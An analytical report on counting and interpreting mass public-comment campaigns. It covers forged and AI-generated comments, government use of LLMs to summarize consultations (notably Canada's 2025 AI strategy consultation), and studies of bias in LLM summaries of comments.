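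Public interest groups don't necessarily represent the public. Only one of the top 100 organizations was a conservative public interest group, and most commenters supported the Obama administration's draft rules and opposed the Trump administration's. The largest organizers also concentrated on the environment. If an official ranked AI risks by the number of letters about each, the ranking would partly reflect the size of the mailing lists held by organizations that care about each risk.

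### Do campaigns change decisions?

Agencies usually acknowledge campaigns, but there is little evidence that they change rules because of them. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules. An earlier version covered about 1,000 campaigns on 21 rules from 2012 to 2016. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports how the EPA treated those campaigns and the comments that companies and other organizations wrote on their own.

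| EPA's response | Campaigns | Organizations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the comment | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references to it | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

Length may partly explain why the EPA referred to campaign letters less often than to other comments. The average campaign letter had only 223 words, and the EPA referred to longer comments more often. The working paper *Lost in the Flood?* (2019) concludes that campaigns have neither enhanced participatory democracy nor turned rulemaking into "notice and spam".

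In *Policy Influence*, another chapter of the dissertation, Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with technical comments. The Sierra Club's lawyers, for example, write a long analysis while its digital team collects signatures on a short letter. The EPA will cite the lawyers, but the signatures may have encouraged the agency to take the lawyers seriously. Judge-Lord therefore compared coalitions that ran campaigns with coalitions that didn't, scoring each from −2 to 2 by how far the final rule moved in the direction it wanted.

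Public interest coalitions with a campaign scored about one point lower than those without, but the campaigns probably did not cause the difference. Judge-Lord traces the low scores to losing campaigns during the first Trump administration. Public interest groups often campaign when they expect to lose, because a campaign can still attract members and donors. A business has less reason to pay for a campaign it expects to fail.

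Two of Judge-Lord's examples show how loosely signatures and success are connected. A coalition of 15 environmental organizations gathered about 944,000 comments in favor of protecting more waters under the Clean Water Act. It got some of the changes it wanted and scored 1 for success. A coalition of three groups got the same score without gathering any signatures when it asked the EPA to stop letting companies use a crude substitute for measuring fine particles in the air.

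These studies could still underestimate the influence of campaigns. Officials who expect a campaign may take it into account before they publish a draft. Brookings' *More than spam* reports that 57% of the EPA campaigns it analyzed asked the agency to finish the rule as proposed. If such a campaign gives officials the confidence to resist industry, the draft and the final rule will look the same.

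Judge-Lord suggests that campaigns work mainly by attracting support from Congress. The dissertation's *Conclusion* calls the number of congressional allies the only clear predictor of success that a coalition can control, but the regression in *Policy Influence* doesn't support this. Each additional member of Congress was associated with an increase of 0.008 points on the five-point scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

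Campaigns may have more effect on how agencies explain their decisions. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* reports that agencies were more likely to add language about environmental justice when groups mobilized more comments. Adding such language can concede little if the rule stays the same. Frawley-Panyard (2026), in *How Public Participation Shapes Policy Outcomes in the Supreme Court*, describes preliminary findings by Judge-Lord that rules may fare better in court when diverse people and groups took part. Copies of one letter add little diversity, even when many people send them.

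### When 8,000 letters count as two

Suppose the senders of the 8,000 letters all ask the government to put children's safety first and say that a popular chatbot has no working age check. Officials should count the request and the claim differently.

The request in a form letter expresses a preference, and each signer's preference may count. People can sincerely want something that somebody else put into words, as they do when they sign a petition. Judge-Lord compares form letters with petition signatures, and the ocean conservation group Oceana described one of its campaigns as a petition with 67,275 signers. If 8,000 people sign a letter asking for children's safety to come first, officials can accurately report that number, but they can't tell from it how many people would disagree.

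The statement about the age check is a factual claim. If the signers copied it from the organizer and the organizer was wrong, all 8,000 letters are wrong. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent reports a set of related reports is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of letters and r is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. If r is 0, officials can't use an error in one letter to predict errors in the others. If r is 1, all the letters have the same error.

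| Correlation (r) | 80 letters are worth | 8,000 letters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 45 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation (r) between letters greatly reduces the value of a large campaign. At r = 0.1, increasing the number of letters from 80 to 8,000 adds the equivalent of about one independent report. No number of letters can count for more than 1/r independent reports, which is 10 in this case.

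The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary if different people had reported on the same thing. If each report has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of n reports has variance σ²/n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The formula gives the number of independent reports whose average would have this second variance.

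This assumes that all the letters are equally reliable and that every pair has the same correlation, which may not be true of a real docket. Suppose ten organizations investigated the chatbot separately and each collected 800 letters, with a correlation of 0.5 between letters in the same campaign and none between campaigns. Each campaign would be worth about two independent reports, so the whole set would be worth about 20. An official who applied r = 0.5 to all 8,000 letters would get about two.

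Officials also have to judge r by asking how the signers could know what they claim, because they can't calculate it from the text of the letters. For a sentence that everyone copied, r is close to 1. If 50 parents each added a paragraph about what the chatbot told their own children, r may be close to 0 for those paragraphs, so officials should assess them separately.

### Forged letters

A signature shows a preference only if a real person agreed to it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some websites over others. *DOCKET* puts the number of comments at 25 million. According to Brookings, millions of them carried the names of people who did not exist or had not sent them. The law professor Michael Herz calls such comments "malattributed."

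New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments the FCC received in 2017 on repealing net neutrality rules were fake. A campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry was responsible for about 8.5 million, and contractors had fabricated people's consent for many of those. A college student who supported net neutrality used software to submit another 7.7 million under made-up names.

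This docket weakens Judge-Lord's conclusion that astroturf is rare. Judge-Lord used only comments from Regulations.gov, the website most agencies share, but the FCC collects comments on its own website, so the data left out FCC comments. The 61 private interest campaigns in the hand-coded sample gathered about 3.1 million comments in total, far fewer than the broadband campaign faked in one docket.

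Forged letters should add nothing to a count of preferences, but officials can still check any argument or evidence in them. Partly for this reason, a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on procedure, concluded that fake names were less likely to mislead officials than people might expect. A Brookings essay that shares an author with the study warns that generative AI could change this by producing convincing fake evidence.

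In 2021 the Conference recommended that agencies consider software to group identical comments and tools to identify or deter automated ones. It also advised them to let people whose names had been misused ask for a comment to be anonymized or removed. This advice is sensible but relies heavily on victims finding out that their names were used. An agency that wants to use the number of signers should also contact a random sample of them. If staff reached 100 of the 8,000 signers and 30 denied signing, about 2,400 of the signatures would probably be false.

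### Letters written by machines

A machine-written letter can be genuine. A parent who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the government, then reads and sends it, has expressed her own preference, just as she would by signing a template. Brookings notes that US law requires only that the commenter be a "person", whoever or whatever drafted the text. Software that detects AI writing is also unreliable, so officials who discarded everything it flagged would lose some genuine comments.

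The danger is that one person can pose as thousands. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model that was primitive by today's standards to write 1,001 different comments on an Idaho health insurance proposal, and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal until he withdrew them. People he asked to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance.

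In a more recent case, Southern California's air quality regulator rejected proposed rules on gas furnaces and water heaters in June 2025 after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a consultant had generated them through CiviClick, a platform that offers AI tools for advocacy campaigns. When the regulator's staff contacted a small number of the people named as senders, some said they had not written. The check was too small to show how many of the comments were false, and the regulator may have had other reasons for rejecting the rules.

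Rewording letters with AI doesn't make them more independent. If a model turns one organizer's claim about age checks into 8,000 different letters, the correlation between their errors is still close to 1. If deduplication software misses the resemblance, an official could mistake them for 8,000 separate observations.

Technical barriers help against the largest floods of comments. According to Brookings, Regulations.gov requires people using its web form to pass a test that is hard for bots, and limits organizations that submit comments in bulk to 500 an hour. At that rate, 8,000 letters would take 16 hours and the student's 7.7 million would take about 21 months. Someone with several accounts could go faster, and the limit would do little to stop an organizer who is willing to wait.

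Brookings also worries that officials who can't tell real comments from fake ones will start to discount them all. People who can offer only their own word are most likely to suffer, since a trade association can easily prove that it exists.

### Can AI help ordinary people comment?

In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) tested whether LLMs could narrow the gap between ordinary and experienced commenters. In their first test, people wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with an LLM's help and some without. People at every level of education said the LLM made writing easier, but those who used it did not report understanding the policy any better. According to the paper's summary, education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

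In the second test, reviewers gave higher quality ratings to comments written with an LLM at every level of education, but less-educated writers did not gain more than others. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the improvement may still matter most to less-educated people if it makes their comments good enough for officials to take seriously. Suppose officials take seriously only comments that score at least 6 out of 10. If an LLM raises the average score from 5 to 7 for less-educated writers and from 7 to 9 for others, the gap is unchanged, but officials now take the typical comment from a less-educated writer seriously.

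This is encouraging, but the participants were answering researchers, not a government, and a higher rating may partly reflect smoother prose. If using an LLM doesn't improve someone's understanding of a proposal, they can't easily notice when the LLM has misdescribed it. Companies can also use LLMs, and their staff can more easily correct the LLM's mistakes.

LLMs may also change what people ask for. *DOCKET* had models comment on draft rules and found that only 18–30% of their feedback matched points that human commenters had made. The models' comments were more general than the human ones and contained fewer arguments from experience. Most models agreed least with labor unions and most with government and industry commenters, and telling them to write as a particular kind of person did not solve the problem. A worker who supplied her own account and demands might get a more faithful letter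 than one who only asked for a comment on the rule, but the test did not involve real people asking for help.

### What should officials do with the number?

Some officials and scholars would ignore the number of letters a campaign produces. They argue that a rule has to rest on facts and law, and that counting letters rewards whoever has the longest mailing list or is most willing to forge letters. They are right about factual questions, such as whether an age check works. But priorities also depend on values, and the number is one of the few signs officials have of what people care about. Public interest groups run most campaigns, while businesses do better with technical comments, so ignoring the number may also strengthen the position of businesses.

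At the other extreme, officials could treat the letters as votes, but a docket usually lacks the safeguards of an election. Regulations.gov does invite people to "let your voice be heard", and it seems undemocratic to ask millions of people for their views and then disregard how many agree. Elections also don't make voters justify their choice with data, and they count only the people who turn up. But an election has a register of voters, allows each person one vote and is widely publicized, so that all sides know they need to take part. If letters were votes, the two oil industry groups would have gained votes by submitting the same people twice, and a harm that affects a small group could never win.

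*Public Pressure* mentions proposals to let people "upvote" comments they agree with, or to add opinion polls to consultations. Upvoting would save officials from sorting thousands of copies of the same comment, but organizations could still send their supporters to vote. A poll avoids this problem only if the pollsters choose who answers, as in a representative survey.

Officials can best use the number as a sign of public concern that they should investigate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote the payday loan rule, took roughly this view when it responded to several campaigns. *Policy Influence* quotes its statement that a rough count "may provide insight as to public interest in a topic", although the law required it to decide on the facts. Eight thousand letters about chatbots and children would be a good reason to examine complaints, test the chatbots and include the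 subject in a survey.

The number of letters a campaign produces reflects the organizer's reach as well as the public's concern. An organization that emails two million people will produce 8,000 letters if 0.4% of them write, while one that emails 20,000 people needs 40% to write. The higher response rate suggests much stronger feeling among the people contacted. Officials could ask organizers how many people they contacted, whether they paid for signatures and who funded the campaign, and publish the answers beside the count.

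## How do governments use AI to read public comments?

If 8,000 parents send the same campaign letter and 50 of them add their own paragraphs, somebody has to find those paragraphs. Officials increasingly use AI for such tasks. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said in July 2026 that US agencies had used it for years to analyze the thousands of comments some draft rules attract, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

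The older tools mostly grouped comments by wording and subject. LLMs can also propose themes, summarize them and draft replies. Many of the choices that determine a risk's rank now depend on the software and the instructions officials give it.

### From letters to a summary

The software first extracts the text from web forms, emails and PDFs, usually along with the sender's name and organization. Officials have to decide whether to include attachments. In the invented docket of 10,000 comments, leaving them out could exclude most of the 450 company briefs.

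Some agencies then split each letter into separate points, which specialists call bracketing. *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process* (Parker, Miracle and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff do this by hand for environmental reviews. They number each letter, mark and number every passage that makes a distinct point, and assign each passage to a subject. Bracketing would separate the evidence, argument and preference in the letter from the parent whose daughter skipped meals. A long company brief would produce many more items than her letter.

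Next, the software groups letters that meet a similarity threshold set by officials. Suppose a parent adds a 60-word paragraph to a 240-word campaign letter, so that 80% of the result is template. With a 90% threshold, her letter stays separate and someone may read it, but with a 70% threshold it joins the group and her paragraph may go unread.

Officials can write the list of themes themselves or have an LLM propose one. An LLM typically reads the comments in batches, lists the themes in each batch and merges the similar ones. If officials ask for the 20 most common themes, a harm that three people report probably won't make the list, even if it is the only one that is new to them.

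A list of subjects written in advance can lead an LLM to label people's concerns as unimportant. Parker and colleagues gave LLMs a list for what was evidently a nuclear power plant. The list put safety, terrorism and the need for power under a heading for comments that were "peripheral" or "not significant", apparently because a federal regulation left those subjects out of the environmental review. An LLM that followed this list perfectly would file a neighbor's fear of a terrorist attack under "not significant".

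The software then assigns each comment to one or more themes. If officials allow only one theme per comment, a comment from a translator who lost work to AI and worries about her son's chatbot will count toward lost jobs or children's safety, but not both.

An LLM's summary of public comments depends on how officials word their request. If they ask for "common themes," the LLM will describe the same comments differently than if they ask for disagreements.

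Finally, staff check the results. They have to choose how many comments to check, whether to pick them at random and whether to see the LLM's label before choosing their own. Staff who see the label first may go along with it. A single accuracy figure can also hide the most important mistakes. If 20 of the 2,001 comments left after grouping report a new kind of fraud and the LLM misses all of them, it can still be 99% accurate.

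### Tools in use

US agencies tested such software before LLMs were widely available. *Increasing Efficiency in Rule Making with Natural Language Processing* describes how the US health department tested a tool that learned categories from sample documents. Before then, contractors and agency staff had sometimes sorted the same comments twice to check the categories. The CDO Council's *Public comment analysis pilot* describes a later tool, built for use across agencies, that grouped comments by topic and flagged those making similar points in different words.

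Parker and colleagues, who worked at an Energy Department laboratory, tested LLMs in early 2024. Six models came close to matching human reviewers on one short letter. On a similar document, every model picked out email headers, contact details and a digital signature instead of the writer's comments. The researchers also trained a model to tell comments from other text. One version recognized 91% of the comments but only 17% of the passages that were not comments, and labeled the rest of those passages as comments too. Missing comments would be worse, because staff can't answer objections they never see, whereas they can discard extra text such as an email signature.

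Current models analyze text much better than earlier ones did. The Energy Department's newer tool, PermitAI, can sort, summarize and group comments on environmental reviews. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center warns in *AI is entering federal permitting public oversight must keep up* that comments are more than data points, because they are one of the few ways communities and tribes can take part.

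Other agencies use AI to detect commenters' opinions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Department of Transportation uses agentic AI, which can carry out several steps of a task by itself, to categorize comments and detect their sentiment.

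Labeling comments "supports" or "opposes" makes some sense for a draft rule, because everyone is commenting on the same text. In a consultation on AI priorities, a parent might write that her daughter had stopped eating, and that she wants chatbots tested but not banned. Officials who saw only a "supports" or "opposes" label would not learn what happened to her daughter or which policy she wanted.

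The EPA has said it may use AI to help read and respond to comments on "certain rulemakings and other agency actions", according to E&E News' *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that agencies should keep AI out of rulemaking altogether because it invents facts and lacks the judgment of experienced staff (Skerry 2026, *Don't Believe the Hype*). Skerry also cites a legal complaint alleging that the Education Department appeared to have used AI to review and answer comments.

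The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* states that the department has no "high-impact" AI uses, a federal category that carries extra safeguards. Any software it uses to sort comments is therefore outside that category. That classification is reasonable for a tool that finds duplicates, but harder to defend for one that determines what a minister or agency head will read.

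The UK government has built a tool called Consult, which proposes themes for officials to edit and then sorts responses into those themes. In 2025 the government tried it on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and reported that the tool's themes were very similar to those officials had found by hand.

### What agency staff hope for and fear

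For *AI and Public Comment*, conservation researcher Brian Erickson interviewed 26 people about public comments at three federal agencies and eight state agencies in Oregon and Washington. Erickson reports that staff hope AI will save time, reduce errors and bias, and help them take better account of the public's views. Some have pasted comments into a chatbot and compared the themes it found with their own. Others ask it what environmental groups said about a proposal, or have it remind them of a group's main points before a meeting.

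One interviewee used AI only as "kind of like an indexing tool" to find passages worth reading, and liked AI because there was never enough time to do justice to the comments. This use makes some mistakes easy to catch, because an employee who reads an irrelevant passage that the AI listed will see that it is irrelevant. It doesn't help employees catch relevant passages that the AI fails to list.

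Staff worried that AI would be inaccurate, lose context or give different answers to the same request. They also worried about how long it would take to check the AI's work. A summary saves no time if an employee has to reread every letter to trust it. Staff were also concerned about protecting commenters' personal information, legal liability and whether the public would accept the government's use of AI.

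Besides accuracy, staff worried that they might lose their skills or their jobs, or that managers would expect more work from them instead of better work. One person, whose agency hires PhDs to analyze comments, thought colleagues would take offense at the suggestion of using AI. This person was also reluctant to give up contact with the people a decision would affect.

These interviews show what kinds of hopes and fears exist, but 26 are too few to show how common each one is. All 26 people worked on environmental policy, where staff have handled public comments for decades. A ministry consulting people about AI for the first time may have fewer experienced readers to notice when a summary looks wrong.

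### Canada's 64,600 answers

Canada provides the most detailed public example of a government using LLMs to read comments about AI. Throughout October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asked the public how to shape a new national AI strategy. The ministry's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, or about six answers each. The ministry called the consultation the largest public one in its history.

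Individuals made up 83% of the participants, and the rest wrote for organizations. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35% worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity and 15% in arts, entertainment or recreation. Only 3,146 people gave information about their age, and four of them were under 18.

The ministry first used SimpleSurvey, a tool that analyzes keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built what it called a classification pipeline with four LLMs: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The pipeline cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages, and outside research experts advised on the method, including how to look for meaningful minority opinions.

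According to the ministry, staff made sure that the pipeline had "at least a 90% success rate" in categorizing answers. If the other 10% were errors, there could be up to 6,460 errors. These would probably not change which themes were largest if they were spread evenly across the answers, but they could make a subject look smaller than it was if they were concentrated in one kind of answer, such as personal stories. The ministry did not explain what counted as a success or how many answers staff checked.

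Officials also used the pipeline's output to draft the summary, and took some passages directly from that output. They disclosed this in a paragraph that appears twice on the same page in almost the same words, which may mean that nobody proofread the final version closely.

The ministry published the summary on February 2, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026), and described its method as "months faster" than traditional ones. AI saved labor, but human readers were a realistic alternative. At one minute per answer, ten people could have read all 64,600 in under three weeks, although sorting them and writing them up would have taken more time.

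The summary doesn't show how many respondents raised each theme. It says respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract AI talent and that concerns about generative AI were "widespread". BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out that readers can't tell how many people held either view. The concerns about safe AI include bias, privacy breaches, lost jobs and the environmental effects of data centers, but without counts a minister couldn't use this list to rank the risks.

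Aaronson and Moreno had left Canada out of their comparison because it did not publish comments, but this time the ministry released the answers without respondents' names. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa credits the ministry for this and for disclosing its use of AI. Scassa suspects that other governments have used LLMs on consultations without telling anyone.

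### Did the summary hide disagreements?

The ministry used the same pipeline to analyze 32 reports written by a task force of 28 experts it had appointed. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist compared the reports with the government's summary and found that the summary softened the experts' advice and downplayed their disagreements.

Regulation was the most important example. According to Geist, nearly all the experts agreed that people won't adopt AI unless they trust it. Some wanted regulation soon, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption, hurt Canadian companies and cover technology that Canada doesn't control. The summary instead described "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined rules.

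Geist also thought the summary lost the experts' sense of urgency. Several said the government's slow purchasing and funding decisions held companies back. Some argued that grants protect weak companies, and that the government would do more good by buying Canadian products. The summary does recommend faster procurement and that the government act as an early customer, but it doesn't present this as a choice between buying products and giving grants.

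Geist was open about an obvious weakness in the comparison. Geist uploaded all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement, rather than relying on a close reading. The ministry had set up its pipeline to find common themes. Some of the difference may come from these different requests, since an LLM asked for disagreements will usually find some.

Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the ministry, gives Geist some support. Khan looked through some of the reports and wrote, according to BetaKit, that the experts' diagnosis was "often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not". He saw disagreement over whether to pick winning companies and whether to move fast or take time to build trust.

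Scassa found a similar change within the summary itself. The section on the public's answers mentions "meaningful regulation", "strict regulation" and penalties for companies that break the rules. The conclusion is milder, citing "regulatory clarity" and a "general consensus" in favor of certification, audits and AI literacy. Scassa considers this a convenient fit with the direction the government was already taking. Scassa slightly overstates the change, because the conclusion still calls for strict liability laws, but it does omit the penalties and the public's skepticism about generative AI.

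The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost makes a broader criticism in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, arguing that the summary flattens conflicting visions of AI into a "false consensus". The summary calls for robust safeguards in some passages and rapid adoption in others, without showing how often people expressed each view. This criticism is mostly fair. The summary does describe respondents as "divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks", but it doesn't show how they were divided.

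### Why counting words doesn't measure opinion

BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, tried to supply the missing numbers. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, its journalists listed words associated with four themes and used a short program to count those words in the published answers.

| Theme | Share of entries with at least one matching word |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35% |
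| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

BetaKit found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. It concluded that the public was divided and that Canadians were as concerned about harms as excited about benefits.

The count can't support that conclusion, because a word shows only that a subject came up, not what the writer thought about it. "AI will never bring the growth you promise" would probably count as an economic benefit, and "I'm not worried about privacy" as a harm. A worker's comment that "the company replaced all of us with a chatbot" might not count, because none of those words is obviously about ethics.

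Many of the words also came from the questions. One question was how to keep research "ethically grounded", another was how to address AI's risks, and another was about Canada's "business enabling environment". BetaKit lists the ten most common word families, and seven of them appear in some form in the questions: ethics, sector, industry, investment, risk, environment and talent. People often repeat a question's words when they answer it, so an answer like "Our business environment needs lower taxes" could easily count as concern about the environment.

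Even if the count had captured opinions perfectly, it would not show that the public was divided. The two totals could come from two opposing camps of about the same size, or from one group of people who each mentioned a benefit and a harm. To tell these apart, BetaKit would have to report how many entries mentioned both.

The ministry's summary lists themes in the same order as the questionnaire, so their order doesn't show how many people mentioned them. AI adoption came second in both. Because of its place in the summary, BetaKit also suggested that the ministry had exaggerated the public's interest in productivity.

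BetaKit's word count is still useful because anyone can repeat it and get the same result, which is harder with an undisclosed set of prompts. It also shows that words associated with harm were common, so a strategy that ignored harms would be hard to reconcile with the answers. To measure opinion, BetaKit or the ministry could have drawn a random sample of 1,000 answers, had two people read each one independently and reported how often they agreed.

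When BetaKit asked questions, the minister's office pointed to the summary and the data but did not explain how it had weighted the answers. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, was not surprised by the lack of detail. She told BetaKit that these documents are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was". That is reasonable for a document meant to inform the public, but officials who have to choose between risks need more detail.

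### The people who refused to take part

Critics objected to the consultation long before the summary appeared. More than 150 individuals and organizations signed an open letter asking the minister to extend the deadline, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey. Scassa notes that the group behind the letter planned to boycott the consultation. In a separate letter, Black scholars criticized the lack of Black members on the task force, and the government then added a Black law student.

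The 30-day deadline favored people with time and staff, and the public got no extension. The task force was supposed to work almost as fast, but the government did not publish its reports until early February.

Some signers of the open letter organized their own People's Consultation on AI, with a guide for local groups holding discussions at work, at school or in their communities. On March 30, 2026, they sent the government 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several were about losing jobs and income. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory human rights assessments for public sector AI and more openness about its use in immigration, policing and national security.

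Others raised the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had deactivated the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activities but had not told the police. The shooting happened after the official consultation closed, so nobody could have mentioned it there.

The totals of 65 and 11,300 don't fairly measure support for the two consultations. A single submission to the People's Consultation could summarize a discussion among many people, while most official participants wrote for themselves. Because of the boycott, the official answers also probably underrepresent some of the people most worried about human rights and labor, though nobody knows by how much.

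### What the strategy did about safety

The government released *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on June 4, 2026. In it, the minister wrote that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions", referring to the people and groups the government had heard from. Under the first of its six pillars, protecting Canadians, the government promises new privacy and online safety laws, protection for elections, a certification program for trustworthy AI products and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track emerging risks and evaluate models.

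The economic promises are more precise. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and up to 250,000 new jobs from AI adoption by 2031. Apart from the $50 million, the actions in the safety pillar have neither amounts nor dates. *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) made the same criticism on the day of the release. A legal analysis on Mondaq called the strategy a "business-first AI agenda" that gave companies no clarity about specific rules.

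The safety promises are hard to trace back to the consultation. According to the ministry's summaries, certification was popular in both the public's answers and the experts' reports. But Scassa suspects that the government already favored such measures, which would explain the match equally well.

Children's safety is the most puzzling case. In the strategy, the government promises to protect Canadians, "particularly children", and to make conversations with chatbots safe. The February summary doesn't mention children's safety. Perhaps people wrote about it and the summary left it out, or perhaps the priority came from other meetings, news events or the government's existing plans. Researchers could begin to find out by searching the published answers.

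By contrast, environmental harm comes up throughout the summary, but no action in the safety pillar addresses it. Elsewhere, the strategy promises "sustainable" computing infrastructure. The safety pillar also names deepfakes, disinformation, algorithmic bias and misuse of personal data as risks, but doesn't rank them.

### Which problems came from the AI?

Much of the criticism of Canada's consultation would apply even if people had read every answer. Seven of the 26 questions were about commercializing AI or helping companies grow, including one about which supports would make Canada's champions "own the podium". Six were about safety, trust or security, and none asked which risks mattered most. No method of sorting the answers could have produced a reliable ranking of AI risks or recovered the views of people who missed the deadline or joined the boycott.

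Officials probably chose to leave out the counts. The pipeline had already sorted the answers into themes, so counting the answers in each theme would have taken little extra work. The ministry may have feared that the numbers would look more precise than they were, but it could have published them with an estimate of the error.

The ministry also received close to 300 papers and letters that did not follow the questionnaire, from businesses, government bodies, non-government organizations, academics and private individuals. The summary covers only the first three groups, apparently because officials chose to leave out the others, even though personal accounts of harm would be most likely to appear in letters people wrote in their own words.

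The AI tools are a more likely cause of errors in sorting answers into themes, and the 90% figure is too vague to show how serious those errors were. Using LLMs also raised a privacy problem that would not have arisen if ministry staff had read the answers. Attard-Frost notes that respondents could not opt out, that some answers contained personal stories and that American companies made three of the four models. The ministry called its pipeline "internal" but did not say whether any data left Canada.

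The smooth, agreeable tone could have come from the AI, the officials or both. LLMs can write this way, and researchers have begun to test what their summaries leave out. But civil servants wrote bland summaries long before LLMs existed, and Scassa points out that people put a spin on things all the time. To settle the question, the ministry would have to release the pipeline's original output, so readers could see whether the disagreements were already missing before officials edited it.

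## What do AI summaries of public comments get wrong?

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyze comments, according to *DOCKET*. If an LLM invents a claim, officials can catch it by comparing the summary with the original comment. They will find it harder to notice when the summary leaves out a point, or when the LLM files a comment under a theme its writer wouldn't recognize. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for such problems.

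### A street vendor and a financial analyst

Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, tested whether LLMs summarize a comment differently depending on who signs it. They took 182 comments on two federal proposals, one about environmental reviews and the other about repealing greenhouse gas standards, and removed everything that identified the writers. They then added an opening sentence with an invented name and job to each comment, and signed it with the same name. They made 32 identities by combining 16 names, each suggesting a gender and one of four racial groups, with two jobs, street vendor and financial analyst. Neither job has an obvious connection to the proposals.

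Eight LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta summarized every version, including one with no name or job. This experiment and a second one on spelling produced over 106,000 summaries. Software measured each summary's length, reading grade level, positivity of tone and closeness in meaning to the original comment.

Only the commenter's job consistently affected the summaries. Summaries of comments attributed to a street vendor were about 1% less similar in meaning to the original than summaries of those attributed to a financial analyst, 3% more positive in tone and 0.7 school grades simpler. All eight models showed the gap in meaning, which ranged from roughly 0.9% for Google's models to 1.3% for Anthropic's. Gender had no detectable effect. Race had inconsistent effects that seemed to depend on particular names. For example, adding the name Thuy Kim changed the summaries more than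 average, while adding Hung Nguyen did not. The researchers used only two names for each combination of race and gender, so they could have missed a real racial pattern.

An average loss of 1% can hide large losses in a few summaries. If one summary in 50 lost half its content and the other 49 lost nothing, the average would be 1%. Kim and colleagues found that the summaries typically differed only by minor rephrasing, but they also found some extreme cases. One model summarized a comment to the EPA in detail when it had no name attached, but when a street vendor had signed the same text, the summary read, "No further substantive feedback was provided". An official searching for substantive comments would probably never open this one.

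Some of the average gap may come from the job titles themselves. LLM summaries often begin by identifying who wrote the comment, and Kim and colleagues don't mention removing such phrases when they describe their measures. Their grade-level formula, Flesch–Kincaid, multiplies the average number of syllables per word by 11.8. "Financial analyst" has six syllables and "street vendor" has three. In a 100-word summary that names the job once, replacing "financial analyst" with "street vendor" would lower the grade by about 0.35, half the reported difference. "Financial analyst" may also be closer in meaning than "street vendor" to a discussion of regulation, which would raise the similarity score.

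Job titles in the summaries can't explain why one summary left out an entire argument. In related evidence from another task, *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports that an LLM gave more positive advice to users who appeared to have high social status, and that a second LLM rated this advice as more helpful. The job effect is therefore probably real, but its average size is uncertain.

### What this means for people without professional help

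Kim and colleagues also rated how well each comment was written. Models' summaries preserved more of the meaning when a comment had a clear position, good support and a logical structure. Spelling and grammar mattered much less. When the researchers added two or more errors per 100 words to the weaker comments, the summaries barely changed.

She may have more trouble organizing an argument than lawyers and trade association staff, who do it for a living. An official can reasonably give a weak argument less weight, but needs an accurate summary to see that it is weak. Comments also scored higher for taking a clear position on the proposal. A parent's letter describing what a chatbot told her daughter might score badly if it doesn't say what the government should do, even though it contains useful evidence.

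The two disadvantages may add up, because the gap between the street vendor and the financial analyst was wider for poorly written comments. Kim and colleagues call this result exploratory and want another study to confirm it.

Commenters could avoid the job effect by not mentioning their jobs, but this would often be bad advice. For example, the truckers who told regulators about sleepless hours at loading docks were worth listening to because they drove trucks. Kim and colleagues removed such references before their test, so their test didn't show how LLMs treat a job that supports the writer's claim.

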